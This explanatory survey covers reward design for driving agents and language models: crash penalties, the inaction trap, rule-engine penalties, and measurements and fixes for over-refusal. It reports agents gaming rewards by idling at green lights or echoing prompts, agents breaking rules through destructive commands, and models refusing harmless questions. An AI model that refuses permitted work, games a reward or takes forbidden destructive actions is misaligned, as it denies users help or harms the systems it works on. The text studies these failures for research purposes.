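G is the total reward for the trip, without discounting, and this value of p is the indifference point. Rearranging the equation gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p/(1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

Knox and colleagues add 0.5 for the half trip that ended in the crash, then multiply by the length of a trip to get kilometres per collision.

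At 0.1 points per metre, a car earns 200 points for a successful 2 km trip, 100 of them in the first half, and 0 if it stays parked.

| Collision penalty | Score for a crash halfway | Successful trips per crash | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | – | – |
| 500 | −400 | 2 | 5 km |
| 5,000 | −4,900 | 24.5 | 50 km |
| 10,000,000 | −9,999,900 | 49,999.5 | 100,000 km |

With a penalty of 50, there is no break-even distance, because a car that crashes on every trip still outscores a parked one. In the other rows, the break-even distance is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. This works when a parked car scores 0 and progress is the only other reward. Discounting doesn't change the break-even distance if the risk is the same on every metre, because gains and losses then cancel out at each step. Ending the episode at the crash doesn't change it either, because a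 driver at the break-even point has no expected future reward to lose.

### What the audit found

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them in detail. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and step length, so they obtained the missing details from the researchers. They could then apply the test to nine of the reward functions, and seven of those gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked.

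The other two ranked the outcomes correctly but still tolerated enormous risk. Under the most cautious function, driving would be as good as staying parked even for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk 16–17-year-olds in the United States. They chose this comparison because people of that age may legally drive there, but not drunk, which gives rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. Their estimate assumes that being drunk multiplies the usual crash risk by 37, so the same driver would crash about 74,000 times as often as an average driver of that age.

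The human figures cover only collisions reported to police, while a simulator may also register minor bumps. This difference could narrow the gap, but hardly by a factor of thousands. One of the nine functions came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

How researchers choose rewards helps explain the result. All eight research groups that described their process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent longer than the agents they used for tuning. If so, the penalty suits a less skilled driver than the final agent.

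Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. These incentives can conflict with safety. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

A reward can also fail in the opposite direction. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that penalised collisions and leaving the road but gave no reward for progress. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is to stand still. The agent learned to drive only because it also trained on human driving and because its simulator replayed recorded traffic, which would hit a stationary car.

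### A lenient penalty for a beginner

The usual defence of lenient penalties is that an agent has to drive badly before it can drive well. With a realistic penalty, the agent may correctly learn that its current driving is worse than not driving. It then falls into the inaction trap, where it stops moving, gets no more practice and never improves.

The table shows the average score per kilometre when each kilometre of progress earns 100 points and the car carries on after a collision.

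| One collision every | Penalty 5 | Penalty 500 | Penalty 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 km | 50 | −4,900 | −4,999,900 |
| 10 km | 99.5 | 50 | −49,900 |
| 10,000 km | almost 100 | 99.95 | 50 |

A beginner that crashes every 100 metres earns a positive total reward only with the smallest penalty. But that penalty gives an agent that already drives 10 km between collisions almost no reason to improve, because becoming a thousand times safer would earn it only half a point more per kilometre.

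Knox and colleagues reply that the effective penalty has to rise with the agent's skill. They would first define a true reward with an acceptable level of risk, then start training with a much smaller collision penalty and raise it gradually to its true value. Starting low would not change which policy is best once the penalty reached that value. Designers could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. Lipton and colleagues raised their fear factor gradually for a similar reason.

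This plan requires knowing the true penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already do so when they weigh costs against deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre of travel were worth $1 more than its other costs, driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million km. A designer would still have to price injuries, broken laws and frightened passengers.

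### Waiting at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL, an agent that drives in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. CaRL receives an image from above showing the exact positions of the road, the traffic lights and other road users, so it only has to learn how to drive. Like many earlier agents, it learns with PPO.

One of those earlier agents, Roach, had a reward that added up separate terms for speed, position and direction. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, use a reward of this type and give the speed term as

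speed reward = 1 − |v − v*| / 6

where v is the car's speed and v* is the speed that a set of hand-written rules considers right, both in metres per second. At a red light, v* is 0, so a stationary car earns the full 1 point per step. When the light turns green and the road is clear, v* is 6 and a stationary car earns nothing until the next red light.

Suppose the light is green for 5 seconds and then red for 30, with ten steps per second and γ = 0.99. A car that stays still for all 35 seconds earns a return of about 58 from the speed term. Driving perfectly over the same time would earn 97. A beginner that sets off and crashes after 4 seconds earns at most 33, before any collision penalty, so it does better to wait.

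Jaeger and colleagues saw an agent with Roach's reward do this after about 2 million training steps. Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, which makes waiting more rewarding. In many training runs the agent eventually stopped doing this, but one fully trained agent still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that slowing down raised its chance of catching the next red light.

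### Route progress times penalty factors

CaRL earns reward only for progress along its route:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers in the current step. Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys the corresponding rule and smaller if it doesn't. T is a penalty that applies only when an infraction ends the episode. Because a whole route is worth 100 points, the car can't collect endless reward by waiting or driving in circles.

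| Minor infraction | Factor | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or against the traffic | 0 | The current step |
| Straying from the lane centre, except at junctions | Falls from 1 to 0 at the lane marking | The current step |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit | The current step |
| A collision predicted within 1 second | 0.5 | 500 steps |
| Exceeding comfort limits | Between 0.92 and 0.5 | 500 steps |

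On a 1 km route, a car that covers 1 metre in a step earns 0.1 points. If it is 4 km/h over the speed limit, it earns 0.05, and if it has also just had a near miss, it earns 0.025. Each penalty halves the reward, so progress is never worth less than 0. If the designer subtracted fixed penalties instead, the total could fall below 0, and standing still would then be better than driving.

A factor of 0 can still be a problem if an untrained agent can't avoid the violation, because the agent then gets no reward whatever it does. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep the comfort factor above 0. These factors reduce only the reward for progress made while they apply, unlike the graded terminations used on legged robots, which reduce all future reward after a violation.

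Major infractions end the episode. They include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest.

The terminal penalty is small so that trying to drive doesn't score worse than standing still. On a 1 km route, a beginner that drives 20 metres and then crashes scores 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 0 for standing still. If the penalty T were 50, the agent would have to get halfway along the route before crashing to match the score for standing still.

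This reward would fail the test that Knox and colleagues applied to the earlier papers, because a crash halfway along the route scores 49 and a parked car scores 0. However, termination makes the effective penalty grow with the agent's skill, as they had recommended. At 10 metres per second and γ = 0.99, a good driver can expect about 10 points from the open road ahead, so it loses about 11 by colliding. An untrained agent with no future reward at stake loses only the 1 point of T.

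Even 11 points is a small penalty for a collision. Discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry, since a one-second delay lowers the value of the road ahead by nearly 1 point. To avoid that delay, a good driver would accept a crash risk of up to about 9 percent. In many such cases, the factor for near misses is a stronger deterrent. It halves the reward for the next 50 seconds, so the driver loses about 5 points even without a collision.

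Jaeger and colleagues argue that the policy that maximizes the reward also maximizes the benchmark's score, since completing the route without an infraction earns the maximum in both. Knox and colleagues' test concerns imperfect drivers and situations with no safe way to finish. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the road. Waiting ends the episode without a penalty, while trying to squeeze past leads to either future reward worth 10 points or a 1-point penalty for a collision. Ignoring the soft factors, the agent should try to get past unless its chance of crashing is above 91 percent.

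Rewarding progress in proportion to distance also does not account for where the journey ends. Knox and colleagues compare a service that always drops passengers off halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both cover half the route on average, but the researchers would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

### Batch size and scale

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards on 36 routes between 1 and 2 km long, with hazards such as cars running red lights. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Each score is an average over five training runs. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded steps the learner uses for each policy update.

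| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

The detailed guidance in Roach's reward helped with small batches, but with larger ones the agent often stood still, which gave it good scores for position and direction but not for speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches reduce the random variation between updates that would otherwise help the agent escape this poor solution.

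The agent may instead have had too few updates. Jaeger and colleagues made the batches larger by collecting four times as many steps before each round of training, so the same amount of driving would allow only a quarter as many updates. When training ended, the agent with Roach's reward was just learning to accelerate and had not yet learned to steer. It might have succeeded with longer training. But fewer updates can't explain why the simple reward did better with larger batches.

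Large batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 300 million steps and the mini-batch size to 16,384. This training run took a week on one server with eight graphics processors. They also gave the agent a wider view of the road. With that view, the larger training run raised the driving score from 31 to 64.

| Planner | How it works | Driving score | Route completed |
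|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | Imitates PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

Unlike CaRL, PDM-Lite receives the type of each upcoming hazard and the simulator's settings for it. It also has special rules for some types of hazard and drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4. CaRL's most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that had run a red light. The benchmark counts these collisions as CaRL's fault.

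The 42-point lead over Roach reflects more than the new reward. Roach's score rose from 22 to 33 when Jaeger and colleagues changed only the training settings, and CaRL trained on 30 times as much data. At 10 million steps, the best result with the new reward was 4 points above the best with the old one. Most of the benefit came from being able to use more data.

### A weaker result with an asterisk

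Lim and colleagues report much lower scores for CaRL on two older CARLA benchmarks. Their own agent, PlanRL, chooses an acceleration and a position across the road, and a separate planner turns these into a path the car can physically follow. The driving scores were as follows.

| Agent | Leaderboard, 76 routes | Dense traffic, Town 1 | Dense traffic, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 75 | 84 | 80 |
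| CaRL* | 58 | 62 | 40 |
| PlanRL | 80 | 95 | 88 |

The asterisk means that Lim and colleagues tested the trained CaRL network its developers had released, but reproduced the other methods in their own set-up. CaRL had trained with a different car model and a different version of CARLA, and Lim and colleagues say they can't guarantee a fully fair comparison.

In Town 2, CaRL got stuck 5.9 times per kilometre, compared with 0.8 for Roach. It also hit stationary objects 2.5 times per kilometre, while Roach hit none. CaRL's trained network performed badly in the changed conditions. A car that responds differently to the same steering and throttle could cause both problems, but this can't be confirmed from the scores alone. Comparing the rewards would require training an agent with each of them in the same car and simulator.

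PlanRL's result does count in favour of the older type of reward. Lim and colleagues trained it with additive terms for speed, position and direction, on at most 10 million steps, and it drove well on these benchmarks. An agent can therefore learn to drive well with such a reward despite the loophole at green lights.

### What happens after the route or the crash

Termination deters an agent only while it still has reward to lose. Jaeger and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved CaRL to nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic. Every nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route earlier. An agent that had finished its route could earn no more reward, so it had no reason to avoid a crash, and the agents drove aggressively to make quick progress.

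To remedy this, Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every step without a terminal infraction. They scaled the original reward to 40 percent and spread the other 60 points over the 150 steps, at 0.4 points each. A car that finishes after 10 seconds can still lose 20 points.

The bonus also changes the indifference point, because a car that stops at once and stays put now collects 60 points. A successful trip earns 100, and a crash halfway through both the route and the simulation earns 49.6, so the parked car correctly ranks between them. The indifference point is now (60 − 49.6)/(100 − 60), or 0.26, successful trips per crash. Driving therefore beats standing still for any agent that finishes more than about 21 percent of its trips, which is still a very tolerant standard.

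In another version for nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues added the rewards for speed, comfort and distance from other cars instead of multiplying by penalty factors, to match the benchmark's formula. With twice as much training data, this raised the score in reactive traffic from 90.6 to 93.1, above the 92.1 of a leading rule-based planner. The same kind of reward worked badly in CARLA because a stationary car gets the full reward for all three. Each nuPlan simulation starts with the car moving at the human driver's recorded speed, so the agent can't begin by standing still.

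In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) handle crashed cars differently. Most vehicles in their simulator, Gigapixel, run copies of the same policy and learn from one another's behaviour. A car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops and stays in the scene. It still receives observations but can't reach its goal, so the result for that car is much like a termination.

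The stopped vehicle becomes an obstacle that the other cars must learn to stop for or drive around. If the simulator removed offenders instead, the road would clear right after every crash and the cars would not need to learn this. Halting offenders adds this practice without extra design work, but it could also obscure the learning signal early on, when crashes are common. A careful car trapped behind a wreck misses its goal just as a reckless one does, so its low return is a poor measure of how well it drove.

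Rowe and colleagues also avoid using a single collision penalty. A car loses α + 0.1v points in a collision, where v is its speed in metres per second and α is set separately for each car, between 0 and 3, at the start of an episode. The policy receives α as an input and learns driving styles from aggressive to cautious. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is between 1 and 4 points, while reaching the goal earns 1. If each trip either reaches the goal or has one collision at that speed, and the much smaller rewards for comfort and progress are ignored, driving scores the same on average as standing still when 50 percent of trips succeed at the most aggressive setting and 80 percent at the most cautious.

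After training, Rowe and colleagues set α to 3 to get a careful driver. A designer who wanted far fewer collisions would need to train the policy on a wider range of α, since its training included no higher penalty.

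## Language models: penalties, inaction and needless refusals

A language model in the inaction trap stops issuing commands or refuses harmless questions, much as a simulated car in the trap stays parked. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, penalizing hazards such as harmful replies or destructive commands. Many recent training methods for language models use no value function, so a penalty changes the policy through a different mechanism than in the earlier cases.

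### States, actions and episodes made of text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is all the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. When a chatbot answers a single question, the episode starts with the question and ends when the model produces a marker that closes its reply.

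For an agent that operates a computer, treating a whole command as one action is often more useful. The software runs the command and adds its output to the text, and the model then writes the next command. The episode ends when the agent declares the task finished or runs out of turns. The reward usually comes only then, for instance 1 if a repaired program passes a hidden test and 0 if it fails.

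Starting a new episode clears the text, but it doesn't undo what the agent did outside the conversation. A fresh copy of a practice container restores a file the agent deleted there, but it can't undo a phone call to a real bank.

### Scoring attempts against one another

As Li and Shi explain in *RLVP* (2026), training for language-model agents has largely moved away from learned value functions. The program instead has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

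Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i, rᵢ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1.

Adding the same number to all four rewards changes nothing, because the mean rises by the same amount. The sign of the reward, which decided whether imitation learners sought or avoided the end of an episode, therefore has no effect here. (A constant for each step would still matter, since some attempts are longer than others.)

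Making a penalty smaller may not change anything either. If three attempts score 0 and the fourth gets a penalty of 1, the advantages are 0.58 for the three and −1.73 for the fourth. With a penalty of 0.01, the advantages are practically the same, because σ shrinks with the penalty. The penalty's size matters only relative to the other score differences in the group.

If all the attempts score the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. This happens on tasks that the model never solves and on tasks that it always solves.

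### A rule engine alongside the outcome

Li and Shi consider agents that make phone calls and settle customer-service problems for people. Such an agent can resolve a billing dispute after phoning outside business hours or calling someone who had asked it not to. A reward for the outcome does not reflect these violations, and Li and Shi note that breaking the rules often makes apparent success more likely.

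The RLVP method keeps the outcome reward and adds a rule engine, a fixed program that checks each action against the situation just before it. The program gives a penalty of −λ to a forbidden action, such as a destructive command, and a credit of +β to an action that meets a requirement, such as reading a file before changing it. It applies each penalty or credit to the tokens of the action itself, so a penalty makes that action less likely in that context.

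To show when such a signal helps, Li and Shi write an attempt's reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome and Φ is the path score, the total from the rule engine. The variance of the rewards within a group is then:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to fix a bug and all fail the hidden test. O is 0 each time, so the first and last terms are zero and the model can learn only from differences in Φ. With β at 0.5, the group might look like this.

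| Attempt | Path score Φ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Only reads files | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes a directory | −1 | −0.5 | −1.41 |
| Runs the tests, then edits a test file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance of Φ is 0.5, so the variance of R is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. Without the rule engine, the variance of R would be 0. In the last attempt, a credit and a penalty cancel out, which is one reason to attach each signal to its own action instead of summing them over the whole attempt.

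The covariance term matters once breaking a rule helps with the task. Suppose the attempt that deletes a directory passes the test. Its reward rises to 0.5, matching the attempt that ran the tests and failed. Both now have an advantage of 1, so the update reinforces the deletion. In this example, β would have to be above 0.75 to push the successful deletion's reward below the group's average. Li and Shi normalise the outcome and the path signal separately before combining them so that neither dominates, but someone still has to decide how much each should count.

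One experiment tested the case of universal failure on real software bugs, using a model with 8 billion parameters that fixed essentially none of them. Training on the outcome alone left the model at about 1.5 productive actions per episode. Two runs with the rule engine reached 6.5 and 11.4, and repeated failed commands and untested edits fell towards 0, but the model still fixed no bugs. Part of the increase in productive actions is expected, because the engine gave credit for some of them.

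### Fewer violations on tasks the agent rarely solved

On practice tasks in system administration and customer service, agents that learned only from the outcome solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. The rules were simple, such as not repeating a request that somebody had just refused. With RLVP, violations dropped to almost none, while success stayed high and the agents took about the same number of actions.

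TerminalBench is a harder test, in which the agent types real commands into a container. The rule engine checked for destructive commands, such as those that delete a directory tree or drop a database. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each method, changing only the random seed. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| | RLVP | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
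| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The agent reduced violations by a factor of 5.6 without resorting to inaction. But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, which left too few successes to show whether the penalty would lower a capable agent's success rate. A capable agent would also find more shortcuts that work, and the outcome reward would then encourage what the penalty discourages, as it does when the deletion passes the test. Li and Shi expect the benefit to persist at higher success rates and name this as the next thing to check.

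The evidence also comes from a company preprint. Li works at Pine AI, which offers an assistant that makes phone calls for its users, and Shi is at the University of Washington. According to the acknowledgements, they directed and reviewed the work by voice, while Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8, did the planning, coding, experiments and writing. Some details are inconsistent. For example, the chart of the main results on the practice tasks gives three seeds in its title but five in its caption.

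### Why penalties alone produced inaction

Li and Shi also trained a model with 30 billion parameters to prove theorems in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. In one version, the model received a penalty for every step that Lean rejected but no reward for finishing a proof or making progress. Its success rate fell to essentially zero on all three seeds.

Four attempts are enough to show why.

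| Attempt | Rejected steps | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries five steps | 3 | −3 | −1.34 |
| Tries three steps | 2 | −2 | −0.45 |
| Tries one step | 1 | −1 | 0.45 |
| Gives up at once | 0 | 0 | 1.34 |

The update makes giving up more likely. A flawless proof would also score 0, no better than giving up, and a model early in training almost never produces one. Once the model gives up on every attempt in a group, all the scores are 0, so the advantages are also 0 and there is no signal to make it try again. A smaller penalty wouldn't help, because dividing by σ restores its full effect.

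A reward for finished proofs changes this only if some attempts succeed. If a proof earns 5 points, an attempt that succeeds after three rejected steps scores 2, which is better than giving up. On a theorem that the model never proves, it never receives the reward, so the penalty again pushes it towards inaction.

With a credit for progress added to the penalty, one seed reached perfect success and the other two failed. Three versions without a penalty kept making progress on every seed. These results fit poorly with the preprint's slogan of penalising the path. But a rejected proof step does no damage, and finding a proof involves trying steps that might fail, so the penalty in this experiment discouraged something the agent needed to do.

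### Four rules for a penalty that leaves the agent working

From these experiments, Li and Shi derive four design rules:

1. Penalise specific, checkable actions, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action the agent should take instead.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes that better action during training, and let a fixed rule decide what counts as a violation.

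In the ablation on the practice tasks, a penalty without the credits or a few scripted demonstrations did not reliably produce agents that succeeded without violations. The demonstrations matter because a credit has no effect until the agent does something that earns it. In one test, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. No reward scheme taught the model to ask for permission, because the model never tried asking. With one scripted demonstration, it succeeded on every new example.

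Fixed rules don't work well for tasks that depend on what a customer wants. On a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as confirming before acting made the agent worse. It could follow every rule by never taking a risky action, and training collapsed within a few rounds. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided the collapse, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone. They covered which booking changes were allowed, but not which ones the customer wanted.

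An alternative to fixed rules is to let a language model judge the violations. Li and Shi tried this with a small model acting as its own judge. The judge caught every violation, and about 6 percent of its flags were false alarms. Agents that learned from the judge averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never succeeded, while agents that learned from fixed rules averaged 0.38 violations and had a success rate of 0.33. Li and Shi blame the false alarms for the difference and call the fixed rules decisive on every seed. But the success rate with fixed rules has a standard deviation of 0.47 over three seeds, which is what you would get if one agent always succeeded and the other two never did.

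### Stacked penalties and an echoed prompt

A reward for the outcome does not protect the agent if penalties can outweigh it. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social media posts about news articles. The reward depended on how closely a post resembled earlier posts that had done well with real users, and usually fell between 0.1 and 0.8.

In the first run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps. By step 100, it had started to produce the same reply, just the article's title and a link, in all eight attempts. Krishnan and Evans describe this as the model discovering that identical replies are safe because they produce no gradient. But a missing gradient doesn't reward anything, so it better explains why the model kept producing identical replies than why it started.

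They responded with more penalties. By then the reward function deducted points for echoing the prompt, for replies that resembled one another, for repeated phrases, for certain patterns of punctuation and for empty replies. Each penalty was only 0.1 to 0.3 points, but an original post could trigger several. If an original post earns 0.5 and loses 0.85 half the time, it averages 0.075, less than a dull reply that earns 0.1 every time. The model then began repeating familiar text, and eventually repeated the instructions from its prompt instead of writing posts, even though the reward function penalized this.

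Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75 percent and also reworded the instructions, so they can't separate the effects of the two changes. They also give conflicting figures for the largest possible total penalty, listing 0.85 as the total before the cut in one place and as the total after it, down from 2.8, in another. They recommend that stacked penalties never add up to more than half of a typical positive reward, a limit that even the reduced total of 0.85 would exceed.

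### From harmful answers to harmless questions

A chatbot that answers questions has its own form of inaction, which is to refuse. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless question earns 1 point, a harmful answer loses P points and a refusal earns 0. If the model can't tell whether a question is harmful and the probability that it is harmful is q, answering is worth (1 − q) − qP. That is more than 0 only when

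q < 1 / (1 + P)

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever the risk is below 50 percent. With a penalty of 9 the limit is 10 percent, and with 99 it is 1 percent. Raising the penalty to prevent a few more harmful answers also makes the model refuse many questions that are probably innocent.

The model can learn to refuse harmless questions. A penalty for answering a question about killing a person can spread to one about killing a frozen computer program because the two share words, as it did from red lava to plain floor. If all the safety training uses harmful questions, a model that refuses everything scores as well as one that refuses only what it should. If the model already refuses a harmless question every time, all the attempts in a group score the same, so group-relative training leaves the refusal in place.

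Researchers call a needless refusal an over-refusal, and they measure over-refusals with harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. A second model labels each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies labeled as either kind of refusal.

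Recently reported refusal rates range from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the subject and the model. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and reported that current models already score close to the maximum on the classic over-refusal tests. Jordan logged blocks by the providers' filters separately from the models' refusals.

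Refusals were far more common in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused research prompts classed as benign 91.7 percent of the time, though there were only 12 such prompts, with five trials each. Across all prompts, including riskier ones, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6 percent, while DeepSeek R1 refused none. Framing the same prompts differently raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6 to 86.7 percent, so a model's refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the prompts were framed.

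Ordinary medical questions led to almost no refusals. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended questions in nine languages to four models and counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information. GPT-5.4 refused in about 2 of 3,600 replies (0.06 percent), and Gemini-3-Flash never refused.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply in full or refuse outright. In one example, a user asks for the electrical details needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 supplied everything when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to". The model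 had learned to react to the wording of the request more than to the danger of the answer.

The new method scores the answer. One grader gives it a safety score s between 0 and 1, with 0 for a severe violation and intermediate values for minor ones. Another gives it a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. The scores below are invented to illustrate the effect.

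| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General advice with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General advice and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Multiplication keeps the reward from falling below 0, as it does with the penalty factors in simulated driving. A bare refusal earns almost nothing, so it is no longer the safe choice it would be if the penalty were subtracted.

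A weakness of the product is that it scores a dangerous answer no lower than a useless one. Suppose the model expects h = 1 for a full answer, but the grader has a probability q of scoring its safety as 0. The full answer is then worth 1 − q on average. If the best safe alternative is worth 0.6, the full answer has the higher expected score whenever q is below 40 percent. If the only alternative is a bare refusal worth 0.1, that threshold rises to 90 percent. The trained model's caution therefore depends on how good its safe alternatives are. OpenAI prepares the model for this by first showing it examples of direct answers, general answers within the safety limits, and refusals with a redirection.

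Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. They used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. In the first comparison, the new safety training made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear and left safety about the same when it was plainly harmless or malicious. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points when the purpose was unclear and 10 when it was malicious.

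Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Much of that gain follows from the scale, because a bare refusal scores 1 point, a refusal with useful alternatives scores 2 or 3, and the training rewarded alternatives. The human reviewers' ratings are better evidence, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy or this scale. They rated 90 percent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the model with refusal training. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of pairs and the other model's in 30 percent.

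The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. A severity score, unlike a single penalty for any violation, penalizes a large violation more than a small one.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work that trains models to explain themselves and suggest safer options. Its own method changes what a refusal contains but not whether the model refuses.

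### Paying for answers to harmless questions

A designer can also reward the model directly for answering questions that only sound dangerous. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine such a reward with a safety rulebook of 107 entries in 21 categories, which the model can choose to consult. They reason that a model trained to recite safety rules learns to associate the rules with refusing.

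The main rewards in their scheme work out as follows.

| Reply | Harmful question | Harmless but sensitive question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 if unsafe | 0.5 for safety + 1 for answering |
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 for safety |

If the probability that a question is harmful is q, answering is worth 1.5(1 − q) and refusing is worth 1.5q + 0.5(1 − q), so answering is better when q is below 40 percent. Without the extra point for answering, refusing would be at least as good at every value of q, and the model would never have a reason to answer a sensitive question.

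Wang and colleagues then ran into a second imbalance. The model consulted the rulebook in most training attempts, so those attempts dominated the updates. The researchers corrected this by weighting each attempt by the inverse of how common its type was in the group. If six attempts out of eight consult the rulebook and two answer directly, the simplest version of the formula gives each of the six a weight of 0.67 and each of the two a weight of 2, so both types have the same total influence.

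The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Safety is the average score on five sets of harmful prompts, and over-refusal is the average score on five sets of harmless ones. Both are percentages.

| Version | Safety | Over-refusal | Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.7 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| One-sentence safety reminder | 77.9 | 12.5 | 41.9 |
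| STAR-1, an earlier safety training | 90.2 | 22.0 | 63.3 |
| STAR-1 with harmless examples added | 83.1 | 18.2 | 57.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, examples only | 96.0 | 16.3 | 47.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | 98.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

STAR-1 more than tripled the original model's over-refusal. Adding harmless examples to it reversed only part of this increase and lowered safety by 7 points. The full method appears to avoid the trade-off, with nearly perfect safety and no more over-refusal than the original model.

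The average was unchanged because over-refusal fell sharply on OR-Bench-Hard but rose on the other four sets, for example from 3.2 to 7.6 percent on XSTest and from 5.3 to 9.7 percent on OKTest. The harmless training questions also came from OR-Bench, so the model improved most on questions like those it had practised. The same kind of safety classifier, Qwen3-Guard, both assigned the training rewards and graded the tests. Still, over-refusal on the four sets that did not resemble the training questions was much lower than STAR-1 produced, so the reward for answering probably did help.

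### Choosing a penalty for a therapy chatbot

In most of these studies the designers picked the size of the penalty without reporting what other sizes would have done. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, tried four. They trained Qwen3-4B to act as a therapist in ten-turn conversations with a patient played by another language model. A third model judged each conversation. It scored nine therapeutic skills from 0 to 1 and flagged up to four safety violations, and the reward was

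R = (sum of the skill scores) − λ × (number of violations)

They tried λ values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 and chose 0.1. The violation rate is the average over the four categories, as scored by the judging model.

| Model | Average skill | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.38 |
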